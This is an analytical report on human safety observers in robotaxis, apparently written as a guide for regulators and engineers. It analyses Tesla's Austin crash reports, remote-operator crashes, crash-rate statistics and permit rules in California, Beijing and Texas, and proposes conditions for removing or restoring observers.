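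A camera's presence also proves little about whether it works. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that a US congressman asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring was effective. The drivers in that case were ordinary drivers, with no employer to review the video. An inspector can test an observer's camera by sitting in the seat and looking at a phone. The test is worth repeating with sunglasses on and at night. Even a good camera shows only where the observer is looking, so a supervisor should also ride along occasionally.

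### Drills

The consortium recommends training drivers on a closed course with deliberate faults, first with the system in a known state and then with failures that require the driver to act. It also recommends random attention tests and regular refresher training, and says companies should never inject faults on public roads.

Observers need the same drills as test drivers but have to learn different responses. While a test driver practises swerving and recovering control of the car, an observer has to practise choosing between "Stop in Lane" and "Pull Over", finding the control without looking, and recognising the few situations in which stopping makes things worse. Chase crews should also practise losing sight of the car and losing the radio link.

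Drills go out of date when the software changes. An observer who has learned that the car starts to brake at a certain distance will misjudge it after an update that makes it brake later. The consortium wants crews to hear about updates and known weaknesses at least daily, before they go out. After any change to the way the car brakes, an observer should also ride through a few normal stops on a track, because a written notice can't convey what a late stop feels like.

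Observers can make the task less monotonous by naming hazards aloud as they appear, much as Uber's co-drivers called out signs. This gives them something to look for every few seconds, and a supervisor can compare the recording with the video. It would tire observers over a long shift and irritate riders, so it may suit test runs better than paid trips.

### When to press stop

The consortium's guideline leaves it to the driver to judge when to intervene. An observer who has only a stop button cannot brake lightly on a suspicion, and so needs a firmer rule about when to use it.

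The company must decide how sure observers should be before they press. Pressing at the first suspicion will cause needless stops, and eventually another driver may hit the car from behind, but observers who wait for certainty will sometimes press too late. Uber accepted the risk of acting too late when it programmed its software to hold off braking for one second. An observer who waits to see whether the car will react adds a similar delay, and if the software has its own hold, the developer must tell the observer about it.

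When a person or cyclist is in the car's path, the observer should press the stop button as soon as the car passes the point where it normally starts to brake. The company can let observers wait longer for a plastic bag or a bird. It should also list the places on each route where observers must not stop the car, starting with railway crossings.

Observers will follow such a rule only if they aren't penalized for needless stops. Uber's bonus scheme graded drivers on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, and the driver in the Tempe crash had earned an award for the last quarter of 2017. After the crash, Uber's internal audit recommended new performance measures that would reward attentiveness. A company using observers could review every occasion when the car braked late, whether or not anyone pressed the button. An observer who failed to press it on several of those occasions needs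 retraining, even if no one was hurt.

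## Checking the crash record of cars with an observer aboard

NHTSA's Standing General Order, in force since June 2021, requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Tesla filed 17 reports for July 2025 to March 2026. All involve Model Ys in Austin that had the automated driving system engaged and carried an employee whom Tesla calls a safety monitor. Most of the crashes were trivial, and an observer could probably have prevented only a minority of them.

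For most of a year, Tesla was the only operator to mark every description in its crash reports as confidential. It then refiled the reports without the redactions, and the descriptions became public in May 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, attributed eight crashes to other road users, seven to the automated driving system and two to a remote operator.

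The speeds and descriptions match the copies of NHTSA's entries on Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* pages, but the coded fields are less reliable. Platform Aeronaut's copy of the entry for a collision with a dog lists a speed of 27 mph and a movement code of "Stopped". In another entry, Tesla wrongly reported an airbag deployment and a tow, then corrected both. The field for the type of driver or operator often reads "None" even where the description mentions a monitor, so anyone counting by that field would conclude that those cars had no staff aboard.

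Other road users caused just under half of the crashes, so Electrek's conclusion that most were not the automated driving system's fault is right only if the remote operators' two crashes count as human error.

### Sorting the crashes by what could have changed them

Fault is a poor guide to an observer's usefulness, because a safety driver can sometimes avoid a crash that is entirely someone else's fault, and some of the system's own errors happen too fast for anyone to correct. The table instead sorts the 17 crashes by the control that could have changed the outcome. The sorting is a judgement based on short descriptions. It reflects what a person with that control could have done, because Tesla did not state where the monitor was sitting.

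| Date | What happened | Speed | What could have changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Car reversed into a wooden pole | 1 mph | Stop command |
| January 2026 | Tyre touched a kerb as the car reversed into a parking space | 2 mph | Stop command |
| January 2026 | Left mirror hit a parked tow truck | 4 mph | Stop command |
| September 2025 | Car hit a metal chain at a car park entrance | 6 mph | Stop command |
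| October 2025 | Mirror hit a trailer hitch | 18 mph | Steering wheel |
| December 2025 or January 2026 | Car punctured a tyre, then touched a kerb while pulling over | 17 mph | Steering wheel |
| July 2025 | Remote operator drove into a fence | 8 mph | Steering wheel, perhaps a stop command |
| January 2026 | Remote operator drove into a barricade | 9 mph | Steering wheel, perhaps a stop command |
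| September 2025 | Dog ran into the car's path | 27 mph | Probably neither |
| September 2025 | Vehicle reversing the wrong way hit the car's side | 6 mph | Neither, perhaps a horn |
| July 2025 | SUV hit the car from behind at a red light | 0 mph | Neither |
| July 2025 | SUV hit the car from behind as it gave way | 2 mph | Neither |
| September 2025 | Pedicab clipped the car's mirror | 0 mph | Neither |
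| November 2025 | Motor scooter hit the car from behind | 0 mph | Neither |
| January 2026 | Bus sideswiped the car | 0 mph | Neither |
| March 2026 | Car hit it from behind as it waited to turn | 0 mph | Neither |
| March 2026 | Truck hit the car from behind at a stop sign | 0 mph | Neither |

A safety driver might have changed the outcome of eight of these crashes, and an observer with a stop command might have changed four to six. The four that an observer could most clearly have changed all happened at 6 mph or less and damaged only property. In the other nine crashes, who was aboard and what controls they had probably made no difference.

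### Slow contacts that a stop could have prevented

In the simplest case, the car was backing out of a blocked alley when its rear touched a wooden electrical pole. With the illustrative delay of 1.8 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², a car moving at 1 mph travels about 85 centimetres or less between the danger becoming apparent and the car stopping. An observer looking backwards had time to press the button. But observers look forwards for nearly the whole shift, and on the rare occasions when the car reverses, they have to turn round or find a rear view on the screen.

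The incident in the parking space, where a rear tyre touched the corner of a kerb, is similar, with a stopping distance of 1.7 metres. However, nobody in either front seat can see a rear tyre make that contact, and a human driver might well have touched the kerb too.

Another vehicle on the opposite side of the street left the Tesla little room beside the tow truck. At 4 mph, the observer needed to press the button about 3.6 metres before the point of contact, but it was hard to judge a gap of a few centimetres beside the left mirror from the right-hand seat. A safety driver sits next to that mirror and could also have backed out or steered closer to the other side. An observer who stopped the car in time would have been stuck beside the truck.

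The other mirror strike happened much faster. The Tesla had turned left into a residential street, where the hitch of a dump trailer in a driveway stuck out into the road. A driver would have moved over a little. Stopping the car by command from 18 mph takes nearly 23 metres, and few people could tell from that far away whether a mirror would clear the hitch.

The Tesla turned left across two lanes of oncoming traffic and hit the chain across the entrance to a car park at 6 mph. Platform Aeronaut lists the time as 01:25, so the chain was probably hard to see. An observer who spotted it from 6 metres away could have stopped the car in time, but the back of the car might still have been in the oncoming lanes.

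The stopping formula suggests that delay was not the main problem in these four slow contacts, since an observer was aboard each time and the car needed less than 6 metres to stop. The observer either did not see the obstacle, misjudged the gap, or did not think a scrape was worth stopping for. An operator could reduce such contacts cheaply by showing the observer the rear and side cameras whenever the car reverses or passes through a narrow gap.

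### The dog and the collisions from behind

The Tesla was in the centre lane, approaching a green light, when a dog ran into the junction from the right. The car slowed and steered left, then slowed further as the dog kept coming. The underside of the front right bumper hit the dog and pushed it into the path of a van. The dog reappeared behind the van and ran off, then turned back towards the road.

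Alvarez counted this against the automated driving system, which seems harsh. The car was already braking and steering away, so a stop command would have partly duplicated its response. The command might have made the car brake harder or interrupted the swerve, since Tesla has not published how "Stop in Lane" affects steering. From 27 mph, a safety driver would have needed about 28 metres to stop and an observer about 40. A driver might have braked hard enough to miss the dog, at some risk from the traffic behind.

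In five crashes, the Tesla was hit from behind while stopped or barely moving. In four of them it had stopped for a light, a stop sign or oncoming traffic, and no button would have helped. The fifth, in July 2025, is more debatable. The car was giving way in a slip lane, a short turning lane that bypasses a junction, and had crept forward to 2 mph when an SUV ran into it. The monitor reported minor pain and sought a medical evaluation. Electrek asked whether such hesitant driving makes a collision more likely. If it does, a safety driver could have pulled out decisively or stayed put, but an observer could only have stopped the car again.

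A chase vehicle behind the Tesla could have shielded it in most of these five crashes. The other driver would have hit the chase vehicle instead, putting its crew at risk rather than the Tesla's riders.

The crash with a vehicle reversing the wrong way in a car park resembles the Las Vegas shuttle crash. The Tesla slowed and steered left, but the other vehicle kept coming. The horn was probably the most useful control, but unless Tesla had provided another way to sound it, an observer would have had to reach across to the steering wheel.

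### When the monitor asked for help

In July 2025, a Tesla with only a monitor aboard stopped on the right-hand side of an Austin street and did not continue. The monitor requested support. A remote operator took control, accelerated and turned left towards the opposite side of the street, drove up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. Tesla classified the crash as a minor injury without hospitalisation.

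The second case, in January 2026, began with a request for help with navigation. The remote operator took over while the car was stationary and drove it straight ahead into a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. The impact scraped the car's front left wing and tyre. The car again had no passengers.

Both crashes were within Tesla's 10 mph limit for remote driving, which kept them mild but did not prevent them.

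It is unclear whether the monitor could have stopped the car. Stopping on command takes 8 to 9 metres at these speeds, and the monitor would first have had to decide that a colleague was making a mistake. That is harder than distrusting software, particularly for someone who has just asked the colleague for help. "Stop in Lane" also may not work while a remote operator is driving. An inspector should press it during remote driving on a closed track, and the company should tell observers that they may overrule a remote operator.

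A safety driver would not have needed the remote operator in either case. An observer could also have changed seats and driven the car, as one did in Austin in August 2025.

O'Kane (2026), in *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators*, placed the monitor behind the wheel in both crashes, and Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* repeats this. Tesla's descriptions record only that a monitor was present. In July 2025 the monitors in Austin normally rode in the passenger seat, so O'Kane's account of the fence crash is doubtful. The account may be right about the barricade crash, in which case the monitor had a steering wheel and pedals but did not stop the remote operator from driving into the barricade.

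### Later crashes with a remote operator

In May 2026 a Model Y stopped on a dead-end residential road in Houston. While a remote operator was helping it, the car went onto a grassy slope, then hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph as the operator kept trying to recover it. According to the description in Platform Aeronaut's copy, no passenger was aboard, but the description does not make clear whether a monitor was. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* reports that Tesla coded the operator as "Remote (Commercial / Test)", which it had not done in any earlier report.

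*Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows* (Lambert, 2026) describes two more crashes from August. In Dallas, a Model Y touched a parked SUV at 0.4 mph while a remote operator was trying to free it from between the SUV and a concrete mixer. In Austin, a car hit a dumpster at about 1 mph while a remote operator was steering it through an alley between the dumpster and a utility pole. Neither car had passengers.

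Someone standing beside the car could probably have prevented all three. A chase crew member could have walked the slope and found the stump, or watched the gap beside the SUV and called out. This is weak evidence for having staff nearby, because an employee was in the car during the fence and barricade crashes. The employee has to help actively, such as by getting out to guide the remote operator.

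Lambert pointed out that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. This is expected, since a takeover that goes well produces no crash report. Tesla does not publish how often its remote staff take over, so nobody outside the company can tell whether five crashes came from ten takeovers or ten thousand. NHTSA required Nuro to describe every remote takeover, and the same requirement for Tesla would show what share of its takeovers end in a crash.

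Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, found no remote driver at the controls in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, two rival robotaxi companies. Waymo says this is because it doesn't use remote driving. Its staff give advice that the car can reject. The one exception is that an agent can prompt a stuck car forward at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles, which Waymo told Senator Markey it had done only in training. The absence of such crashes therefore reflects a different design rather than more skilful remote drivers.

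### What crash reports leave out

According to NHTSA's 2022 summary of the order, a crash is reportable if the automated driving system was in use within the 30 seconds before it and the crash caused damage or injury. If an observer prevents a crash, there is nothing to report, so the data omit the stops behind the UPS truck and before the railway crossing. In autumn 2025 Electrek noted that there were no figures on how often Tesla's monitors prevented crashes, and the 17 reports cannot show this either.

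This gap biases the re-sorting against observers. The re-sorting includes only emergencies in which the monitor failed or could not help, while an observer's successful interventions would be in the stop logs.

The other large gap in the crash record is which seat the monitor occupied. Electrek reported that Tesla moved its monitors to the driver's seat in September 2025, while EVMagz described this only for some trips. *Tesla Robotaxis* (Motorhead, 2026) puts them in the front passenger seat throughout. Fourteen of the 17 crashes date from September or later, so as few as three may have involved a passenger-seat observer. If a monitor was at the wheel when the Tesla backed into the pole, that crash is evidence about safety drivers. NHTSA could fix this by adding fields for the employee's seat and the controls within reach.

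Crash reports also miss bad driving that doesn't cause a crash. In October 2026 NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes. An observer can see the speedometer and school signs, and a city could ask for the observers' notes.

The last problem is mileage, without which a crash count means little. In October 2025, Tesla gave a figure of 250,000 miles. Electrek divided that by the four crashes then known and got one every 62,500 miles, but later filings show seven crashes by the end of September, or one every 36,000 miles. For the period to November, Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* uses a total of about 500,000 miles, while Fortune (2026) put it at about 700,000 paid miles. With nine crashes by then, the rates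 are one every 56,000 and 78,000 miles, respectively.

Paid miles are also the wrong denominator for all 17 crashes, because at least ten happened with no passenger aboard, when the car was presumably not earning a fare. Using paid miles alone therefore overstates the crash rate.

NHTSA does not adjust these data for miles driven or fleet size, so it warns against using them to rank companies. The same objection applies to comparing one company's cars with and without observers.

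### After the observers left

Tesla began removing monitors from its Austin cars in January 2026, but some cars still had them in the spring. Asianet Newsable reported that in early April a pickup hit a stationary Model Y with only a monitor inside. By August the change looked complete. A crowdsourced project logged 170 rides in 54 Austin cars over two weeks, and none had a monitor, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*. The project includes only the rides that people log, and its creator had spent the summer as an intern on Tesla's robotaxi team.

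On 22 July 2026 Tesla told investors that its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles without a monitor and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The company has not defined "notable". By Motorhead's November count, cars without monitors had six reportable crashes in May and June. So "notable" must exclude the tree-stump crash, and probably also a June crash in which an SUV reversed into a Tesla carrying a passenger and the Tesla needed a tow. Those crashes were minor and the SUV's driver may have been to blame, but a regulator should not accept the claim until Tesla says what it leaves out.

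The bollard collision came about four weeks later, so it does not contradict the claim. A rider in Austin filmed a car with nobody at the wheel failing to get round a kerb extension marked with plastic posts. The car crept forward, reversed, crept forward again and drove through the posts with a thud. Street View images show that the posts had been there since at least February 2024. It is unclear whether a remote operator approved the manoeuvre.

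An observer would have been well placed to prevent this, because the car was moving slowly, the posts were in plain view and the car's hesitation was a warning. Someone would still have had to drive it round the posts after it stopped. A remote operator who was watching could also have stopped it, so the incident is stronger evidence for having a person pay attention than for putting that person in the passenger seat.

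From the latest filings, Motorhead counted 43 robotaxi crashes through September 2026, 19 involving cars with monitors and 24 involving cars without. Driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. In one September crash, a Model Y near roadworks in Dallas drove over a pothole at 29 mph with two riders aboard, one of whom later said they had sought medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. At that speed, a car travels about 44 metres before a stop command brings it to a halt. A safety driver who saw the pothole could have slowed a little or steered round it.

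The raw crash rate is lower for the cars without monitors. Fortune reported 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles to mid-January with monitors aboard, or one every 57,000 miles. Motorhead reported 24 crashes in nearly 2 million driverless miles, or about one every 83,000 miles. These rates do not establish that removing the monitors made the cars safer, or even that it did no harm.

Chance alone could explain the difference. If crashes occur independently at a steady rate, 14 crashes in 800,000 miles are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate between one every 34,000 miles and one every 105,000. The range for the driverless cars is about one every 56,000 to 130,000 miles, so the two ranges mostly overlap.

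The driving also differed, because the cars without monitors ran newer software and some of them operated in Dallas and Houston, where Tesla began with small service areas. Tesla chose when and where to remove each car's monitor, and presumably started where it was most confident. The two mileage figures may also cover different things, since Fortune's covers paid miles and Motorhead's may include empty ones. Reporting may differ too, because a monitor feels a 1 mph bump against a pole, while in an empty car Tesla has to detect it some other way.

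Even the trend among the driverless cars is uncertain. Motorhead reports in its headline that the robotaxis have become less safe. But if Tesla had driven 380,000 miles by 22 July and nearly 2 million by the end of September, it covered about 1.6 million miles in those ten weeks, with roughly one crash every 100,000 miles. That would be a clear improvement on the months before, though one of the mileage figures could be wrong.

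Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counted four crashes of driverless Cybercabs and four of Cybercabs that Tesla had fitted with steering wheels and brake pedals for a human supervisor. The driverless cars' crashes were all in Austin, while the supervised cars crashed in four cities. Without the miles each group drove, these counts cannot show whether one group crashed at a higher rate.

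Only one pair of crashes is nearly matched. In September 2025 a Tesla with a monitor aboard turned into an Austin car park and hit a chain at 6 mph. In May 2026 another Tesla, apparently with nobody aboard according to Platform Aeronaut's copy of the report, turned into a Dallas car park and hit a chain at 5 mph. The monitor made no difference to the result. One pair proves very little, but it fits the impression from the pole and the tow truck that monitors don't help much against small obstacles at low speed.

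Tesla could make a much better comparison from its own records. For several months in 2026, it ran cars with and without monitors in Austin at the same time. If it published each group's miles and crashes by street, month and software version, along with every stop a monitor ordered, an outside analyst could estimate what the monitors had prevented.

### Records from Cruise and China

In a February 2026 presentation, NHTSA (2026) covered a much larger set of 1,493 crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems between July 2021 and June 2025. It recorded whether each vehicle had a safety driver or was driverless, but had no separate category for passenger-seat observers, so the totals cannot show whether observers help. The 15 shuttle crashes in the set may deserve a closer look, since a shuttle attendant with a stop button has much the same job as an observer.

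Cruise's passenger-seat tests began about six months before NHTSA's order, so the federal data don't cover those months. The company's 2024 Houston cars fall within the period the data cover. It is better to look for them in the crash descriptions than to rely on the operator field, which was often wrong in Tesla's reports.

Beijing may have better evidence than NHTSA, because its test rules require developers to log which seat each command came from. Tesla's 17 reports lack that information. A researcher with access to Baidu's and Pony.ai's logs could count the stops observers ordered and check what the car would have hit if it had not stopped.

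## Permits, stages and the decision to remove the observer

A company's permit largely determines whether anyone outside the company sees its stop logs. Regulators disagree about how to classify a car with an empty driver's seat and an employee in the passenger seat. In California such a car needs a driverless permit. Beijing issued a new permit when the employee moved to another seat. Texas required no permit until May 2026, and its current law leaves the observer's status unclear.

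| Rules | Employee in the passenger seat | Nobody aboard |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2020 | Driverless testing permit | Same permit |
| California, since April 2026 | Driverless testing permit, after 50,000 miles with a test driver | Same permit |
| Beijing, 2022 | Permit for that seat | Further permit |
| Texas, until 28 May 2026 | No permit | No permit |
| Texas, since 28 May 2026 | Unclear for commercial trips | Authorisation for commercial trips |

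### California's driver's-seat test

California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), which applied when Cruise began its passenger-seat tests, defines a test driver as a person in the driver's seat who can take physical control at any time. A company needs a driverless testing permit to test on public roads without a test driver. An employee who rides along to monitor the car does not change its classification as a test vehicle. Cruise therefore needed the driverless permit in 2020, even with an operator in the passenger seat.

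Moving the employee from the driver's seat to the passenger seat also changed what the state required of them. A test driver had to have a good driving record and complete a company course that included defensive driving and recovery from dangerous situations. The driverless permit waived those requirements and instead required trained remote operators, a monitored communication link and a plan for police and fire crews. The testing rules did not require Cruise's observers to have a driving licence unless the company classed them as remote operators.

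The current rules, in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, keep the driver's-seat test but now also require a company to drive 50,000 miles with a test driver before applying for a driverless permit. The driving must cover the area and conditions the company wants to operate in. For a vehicle with a top speed of 25 mph, the requirement is 10,000 miles. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The safety case must include the average and maximum latency of the remote-assistance link. To extend its area or hours, raise its top speed by more than 15 mph or add a new model, the company must apply again and show 25,000 miles with a test driver.

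California's rules set out permits in stages, but none of the stages is for an observer. A company with a driverless permit can put an employee in the passenger seat and later remove them, and neither change is on the list of changes that require a new application. A permit is therefore some evidence that the state has examined the car, but it isn't evidence that anyone has examined the observer's button.

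The reporting rules have a similar gap. Each month, companies must report every time a test driver took over because of a system failure, even if a simulation predicts that nothing would have happened. An observer is not a test driver, so this requirement doesn't cover an observer's stop, although the current rules do require a report of a "vehicle immobilization" if a person then has to drive the car out of a traffic lane. The 2020 rules were better on this point because, for driverless cars, they counted any occasion when safety required someone to deactivate the automation.

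Neither California testing permit allows a company to charge for rides, so Tesla could not have run its Austin service, which had an observer and paying riders, under one. The California Public Utilities Commission has separate requirements for robotaxi services, which the 2026 rules left unchanged, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

### Beijing's seat-by-seat permits

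Beijing made testing with an observer in the passenger seat a separate permit stage. Baidu and Pony.ai had tested there with safety drivers at the wheel and had been allowed to charge fares since November 2021. *Beijing approves nation's first driverless robotaxi permits* (Fan, 2022) reports that in April 2022 the city let them move the employee to the front passenger seat in 14 cars, within 60 square kilometres of Yizhuang, a southern suburb. Baidu's rides in these cars were free and ran from 10 am to 4 pm, which avoided darkness and most of the rush hour.

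In November 2022 the employee moved to the back seat. Fan (2022) reported in *Beijing grants autonomous driving permits to robotaxis* that each company could run up to ten such cars in a zone of the same size in Yizhuang. Keeping the area constant was sensible because, if problems had increased after the change, the city could have suspected the empty front seats first rather than unfamiliar streets.

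An employee in the back seat has a poor view of the road and may have no controls within reach, so they can do little in an emergency. They can still reassure a rider, or move to the driver's seat and drive if the car gets stuck. Putting the employee in the back makes sense as a test of whether the car can operate without an observer while help is still close by, but it is a poor choice if the car still needs someone to stop it.

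Fan's reports give no mileage or safety threshold for either step. The two steps were about seven months apart, but it is unclear whether the companies spent that time meeting a target or waiting for a decision. A city copying the sequence would have to set its own conditions.

In April 2022 Baidu's head of safety operations, Wei Dong, expected cars with no employee aboard within six months. Baidu received permits for them that August, but in Chongqing and Wuhan rather than Beijing, according to Auto Futures' *Baidu Granted China's First-Ever Permits for Commercial Fully Driverless Ride-Hailing Services* (2022). Baidu had first gone through licensing with an operator in the driver's seat and then in the passenger seat. In late 2022 it could run paid rides with no employee aboard in those two cities, while Beijing still required one in the back seat. A company's permit stage in one city is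 weak evidence that its cars are ready for another, since the streets and the regulator's caution differ.

Baidu cited more than 32 million kilometres of testing to support its August announcement. That total covers many cities and software versions, so it does not show how the latest version drives in Wuhan.

### Texas before and after Senate Bill 2807

When Tesla launched in Austin in June 2025, Texas law allowed a car to drive itself with or without a person inside, so the observer in the passenger seat was Tesla's choice. The car had to be registered and insured, carry a recording device, meet federal standards, and be able to obey traffic law, but the company did not need a permit. Cities could not set their own rules, and a month before the launch a city spokesman told Fortune (2025) that Austin could not require Tesla to share information in advance.

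The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, requires state authorisation for commercial trips without a "human driver". To get it, a company must declare that its vehicles meet the earlier conditions and can reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails, and must have given the state a plan for emergency crews. The department must approve any application that meets these requirements. The law sets no minimum test mileage and requires no stage with a safety driver, and the authorisation does not expire. Cities still may not regulate these vehicles.

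It is unclear whether an observer is a human driver under this law. The act defines a human driver as a person in the vehicle who controls "all or part" of the driving task, and does not specify where that person must sit. Its list of driving functions includes braking and monitoring the road. A company could argue that an observer who watches the road and can stop the car controls part of the task, so its trips need no authorisation. An opponent would answer that an observer who presses a button once a week controls nothing the rest of the time. The earlier law avoided this ambiguity by counting only a person who controlled the entire task as a human driver.

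A chase crew cannot be the human driver because they are not in the car. A company planning to use a chase vehicle or a passenger-seat observer for commercial trips should get the department's interpretation of the rules in writing.

The act took effect on 1 September 2025, but companies did not have to hold an authorisation until 28 May 2026 because the state first had to write detailed rules, according to Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Tesla then registered 42 cars and Waymo 577. The Next Web's *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577* (2026) notes that Tesla certified its own cars as Level 4 but had earlier classed them as Level 2, which requires a human driver to supervise.

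### Why Tesla moved its monitors to the driver's seat

On 1 September 2025 Tesla extended its Austin service to motorways and began putting monitors behind the wheel. The new law took effect on the same day, so either the motorway driving or the law could explain moving the monitors.

Tesla's explanation, in a post that ArenaEV quotes, was that monitors sat in the driver's seat only on trips with motorway driving, as a "self-imposed cautious first step".

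Electrek's *Tesla moves ‘Robotaxi’ safety monitor from passenger to driver’s seat* argued that a new law might better explain the move. It said the law required truly driverless cars to qualify as Level 4 or 5, which rules out human oversight. With a safety driver at the wheel, the system would count as Level 2, so Tesla could continue without meeting that standard. Gizmodo's *Tesla Makes a Huge Move to Appease Regulators* also attributed the move to the new rules, along with Tesla's growing ambitions.

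The legal explanation has some merit, because a person at the wheel is plainly a human driver, while an observer may not be. A careful lawyer might have preferred the clear case even before the deadline. But nobody had to comply for almost nine months, and Tesla began removing its monitors altogether in January 2026, four months before the law became enforceable. That is hard to explain if the company had rearranged its staff to satisfy the law.

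Electrek's reading of the law is also doubtful. The 2025 act removed from Texas's definition of an automated driving system the requirement that it drive "without any intervention or supervision by a human operator", so any legal problem with an observer's supervision would have been greater before September than after.

The motorway explanation makes engineering sense. With the illustrative delays and braking rates from the 35 mph example, a safety driver at 65 mph stops in about 104 metres and an observer using a stop command in about 158. The gap is 54 metres, three times as large as at 35 mph. A car stopped in a motorway lane is also in serious danger of being hit from behind, which a safety driver can avoid by steering to the hard shoulder.

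Motorways were probably the main reason the monitors moved. Riders' videos from that autumn could test this by showing whether monitors stayed in the passenger seat on trips that used only city streets. EVMagz's account suggests they did, as Tesla's explanation implies. If the law had been the reason, they should have moved on every trip.

### What a stage can prove

Of these three places, only Beijing treated removing the observer as a separate decision. Elsewhere the company makes that decision, so a city or a safety engineer needs to know what evidence to ask for.

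A small fleet drives too few miles to prove that it rarely causes serious crashes. If such crashes happen at a steady rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. Driving n miles without a serious crash therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that they happen less than once every n/3 miles. For California's 50,000 miles, that limit is one crash every 17,000 miles, which would be a terrible record.

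Showing that serious crashes happen less than once in a million miles takes three million miles without one. Ten cars, the limit for each company in Beijing's rear-seat stage, would need more than eight years to drive that far at 100 miles a day each. No company will keep observers that long, so the decision to remove them has to rest on events more common than crashes.

The most useful of these are the observer's stops. They are frequent enough to count after a few weeks, and each comes with a log. But a simple rate of stops per mile is misleading because it gives a stop at a railway crossing the same weight as one for a plastic bag. An observer intervened at a railway crossing in July 2025, and Fortune quotes the rider as describing the 42-minute trip as "almost perfect" apart from that.

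The rate also depends on the observer. If stops become rarer over three months, the car may have improved, or the observers may have stopped paying attention. A company can tell the difference by having reviewers watch a random sample of trips without knowing when the observers pressed the button. If the reviewers find 20 dangerous moments and the observers responded to 12 of them, the observers are catching about 60%, and the number of dangerous moments is well above the number of stops.

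A chase phase produces less evidence about how well the car drives. The crew see many errors late or not at all, so a lack of stops is poor evidence that the car drove well.

### Replaying the stops

When an observer stops the car, engineers can't see what it would have done next, so they replay the event in simulation without the stop. They start from the sensor data recorded just before the observer pressed the button, run the same software version, and see whether the car brakes by itself. Then they sort the results by what the car would have hit and how fast.

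Replays become less reliable with each simulated second. Once the simulated car goes further than the real one did, the recording no longer shows what its cameras would have seen, so the engineers have to generate the view and guess how other people would have reacted. For the UPS truck in Austin, the result depends on whether the truck driver would have noticed the Tesla and stopped. To present such a result honestly, the engineers need to simulate several reactions and report how many end in a collision.

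A company that wants to end a stage has an incentive to choose assumptions that make the simulated outcomes look safer. This is a good reason for California's rule that companies must report test drivers' takeovers whatever the simulations predict. A regulator should ask for the full list of observers' stops alongside the simulated replays, and pick a few events for someone outside the company to simulate.

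Suppose a fleet drives 50,000 miles and its observers stop the cars 40 times. The replays suggest that 30 stops were unnecessary, eight prevented scrapes and two prevented the car from hitting a cyclist. If the fleet has ten cars that drive a total of 1,000 miles a day, removing the observers would mean hitting a cyclist about every 25 days. The decision to remove them should depend on those two stops, regardless of the other 38.

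### Practising without the observer's help

Besides preventing crashes, observers reassure riders, close doors and drive the car away when it gets stuck. If they do all this until they are removed, the company will not know how well it can operate without them.

In the final weeks of a stage, the company should rehearse running the car without the observer. The observer stays in the seat and still stops the car in an emergency, but leaves everything else to the car and the remote staff. The company records how often the car gets stuck in a traffic lane, how long it stays there and who frees it. If the observer has to step in because a fire engine is waiting, that counts as a failure of the rehearsal.

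Tesla's fence and barricade crashes happened after a monitor had asked for remote help. With nobody aboard, remote help is usually the only help that can arrive within a minute. Crashes like these are therefore a reason to keep observers longer, even though the automated driving system did not cause them.

A rehearsal with an observer in the car cannot show how riders behave when they are alone. Some will unbuckle, hold a door open or fall asleep and not wake up at the destination, and most will behave better with an employee in the car. A company can learn about this only by removing the observer from a few cars, on quiet routes, with staff ready to drive to the scene.

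### Conditions for removing the observer

A regulator could turn this into a set of conditions. The numbers are suggestions, and a city with faster roads should ask for more.

1. The company publishes its conditions before the stage begins. A target date is not a condition.
2. Only miles on the streets, at the hours and in the weather of the planned service count.
3. The count starts again after any software update that changes how the car detects objects or brakes.
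4. In the last 50,000 miles, no stop has a replay in which the car hits a person, or hits anything else at more than walking pace.
5. Reviewers have checked a sample of trips for dangers that the observers missed, and have added them to the list of events to replay.
6. For at least a month, remote staff have freed stuck cars without the observer's help, within a time that the fire department accepts.
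7. The company first removes observers from a few cars and keeps them in the rest, on the same streets, so that it can compare the two groups.

Condition 4 is strict, but by the formula above, 50,000 clean miles rule out only dangerous errors that happen more often than about once every 17,000 miles. The first cars without observers should therefore be few and slow.

### Going back a step

Most plans describe how a fleet advances from one stage to the next. They also need to state what would bring the employee back into the vehicle, and in which seat. The choice of seat depends on which control would have helped in the event that prompted the return.

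| Event | Step back |
|---|---|
| The car hits a person, or a replay shows that it would have | Safety driver in every car with that software |
| The car repeatedly hits objects at low speed | Observer, with rear and side camera views |
| The car hits something it should have steered around at speed | Safety driver |
| An update changes how the car brakes | Observer, until the car has repeated its test miles |
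| The service adds motorways or faster roads | Safety driver on those trips |
| Remote staff cannot free stuck cars in time | Fewer cars, or a crew stationed nearby |

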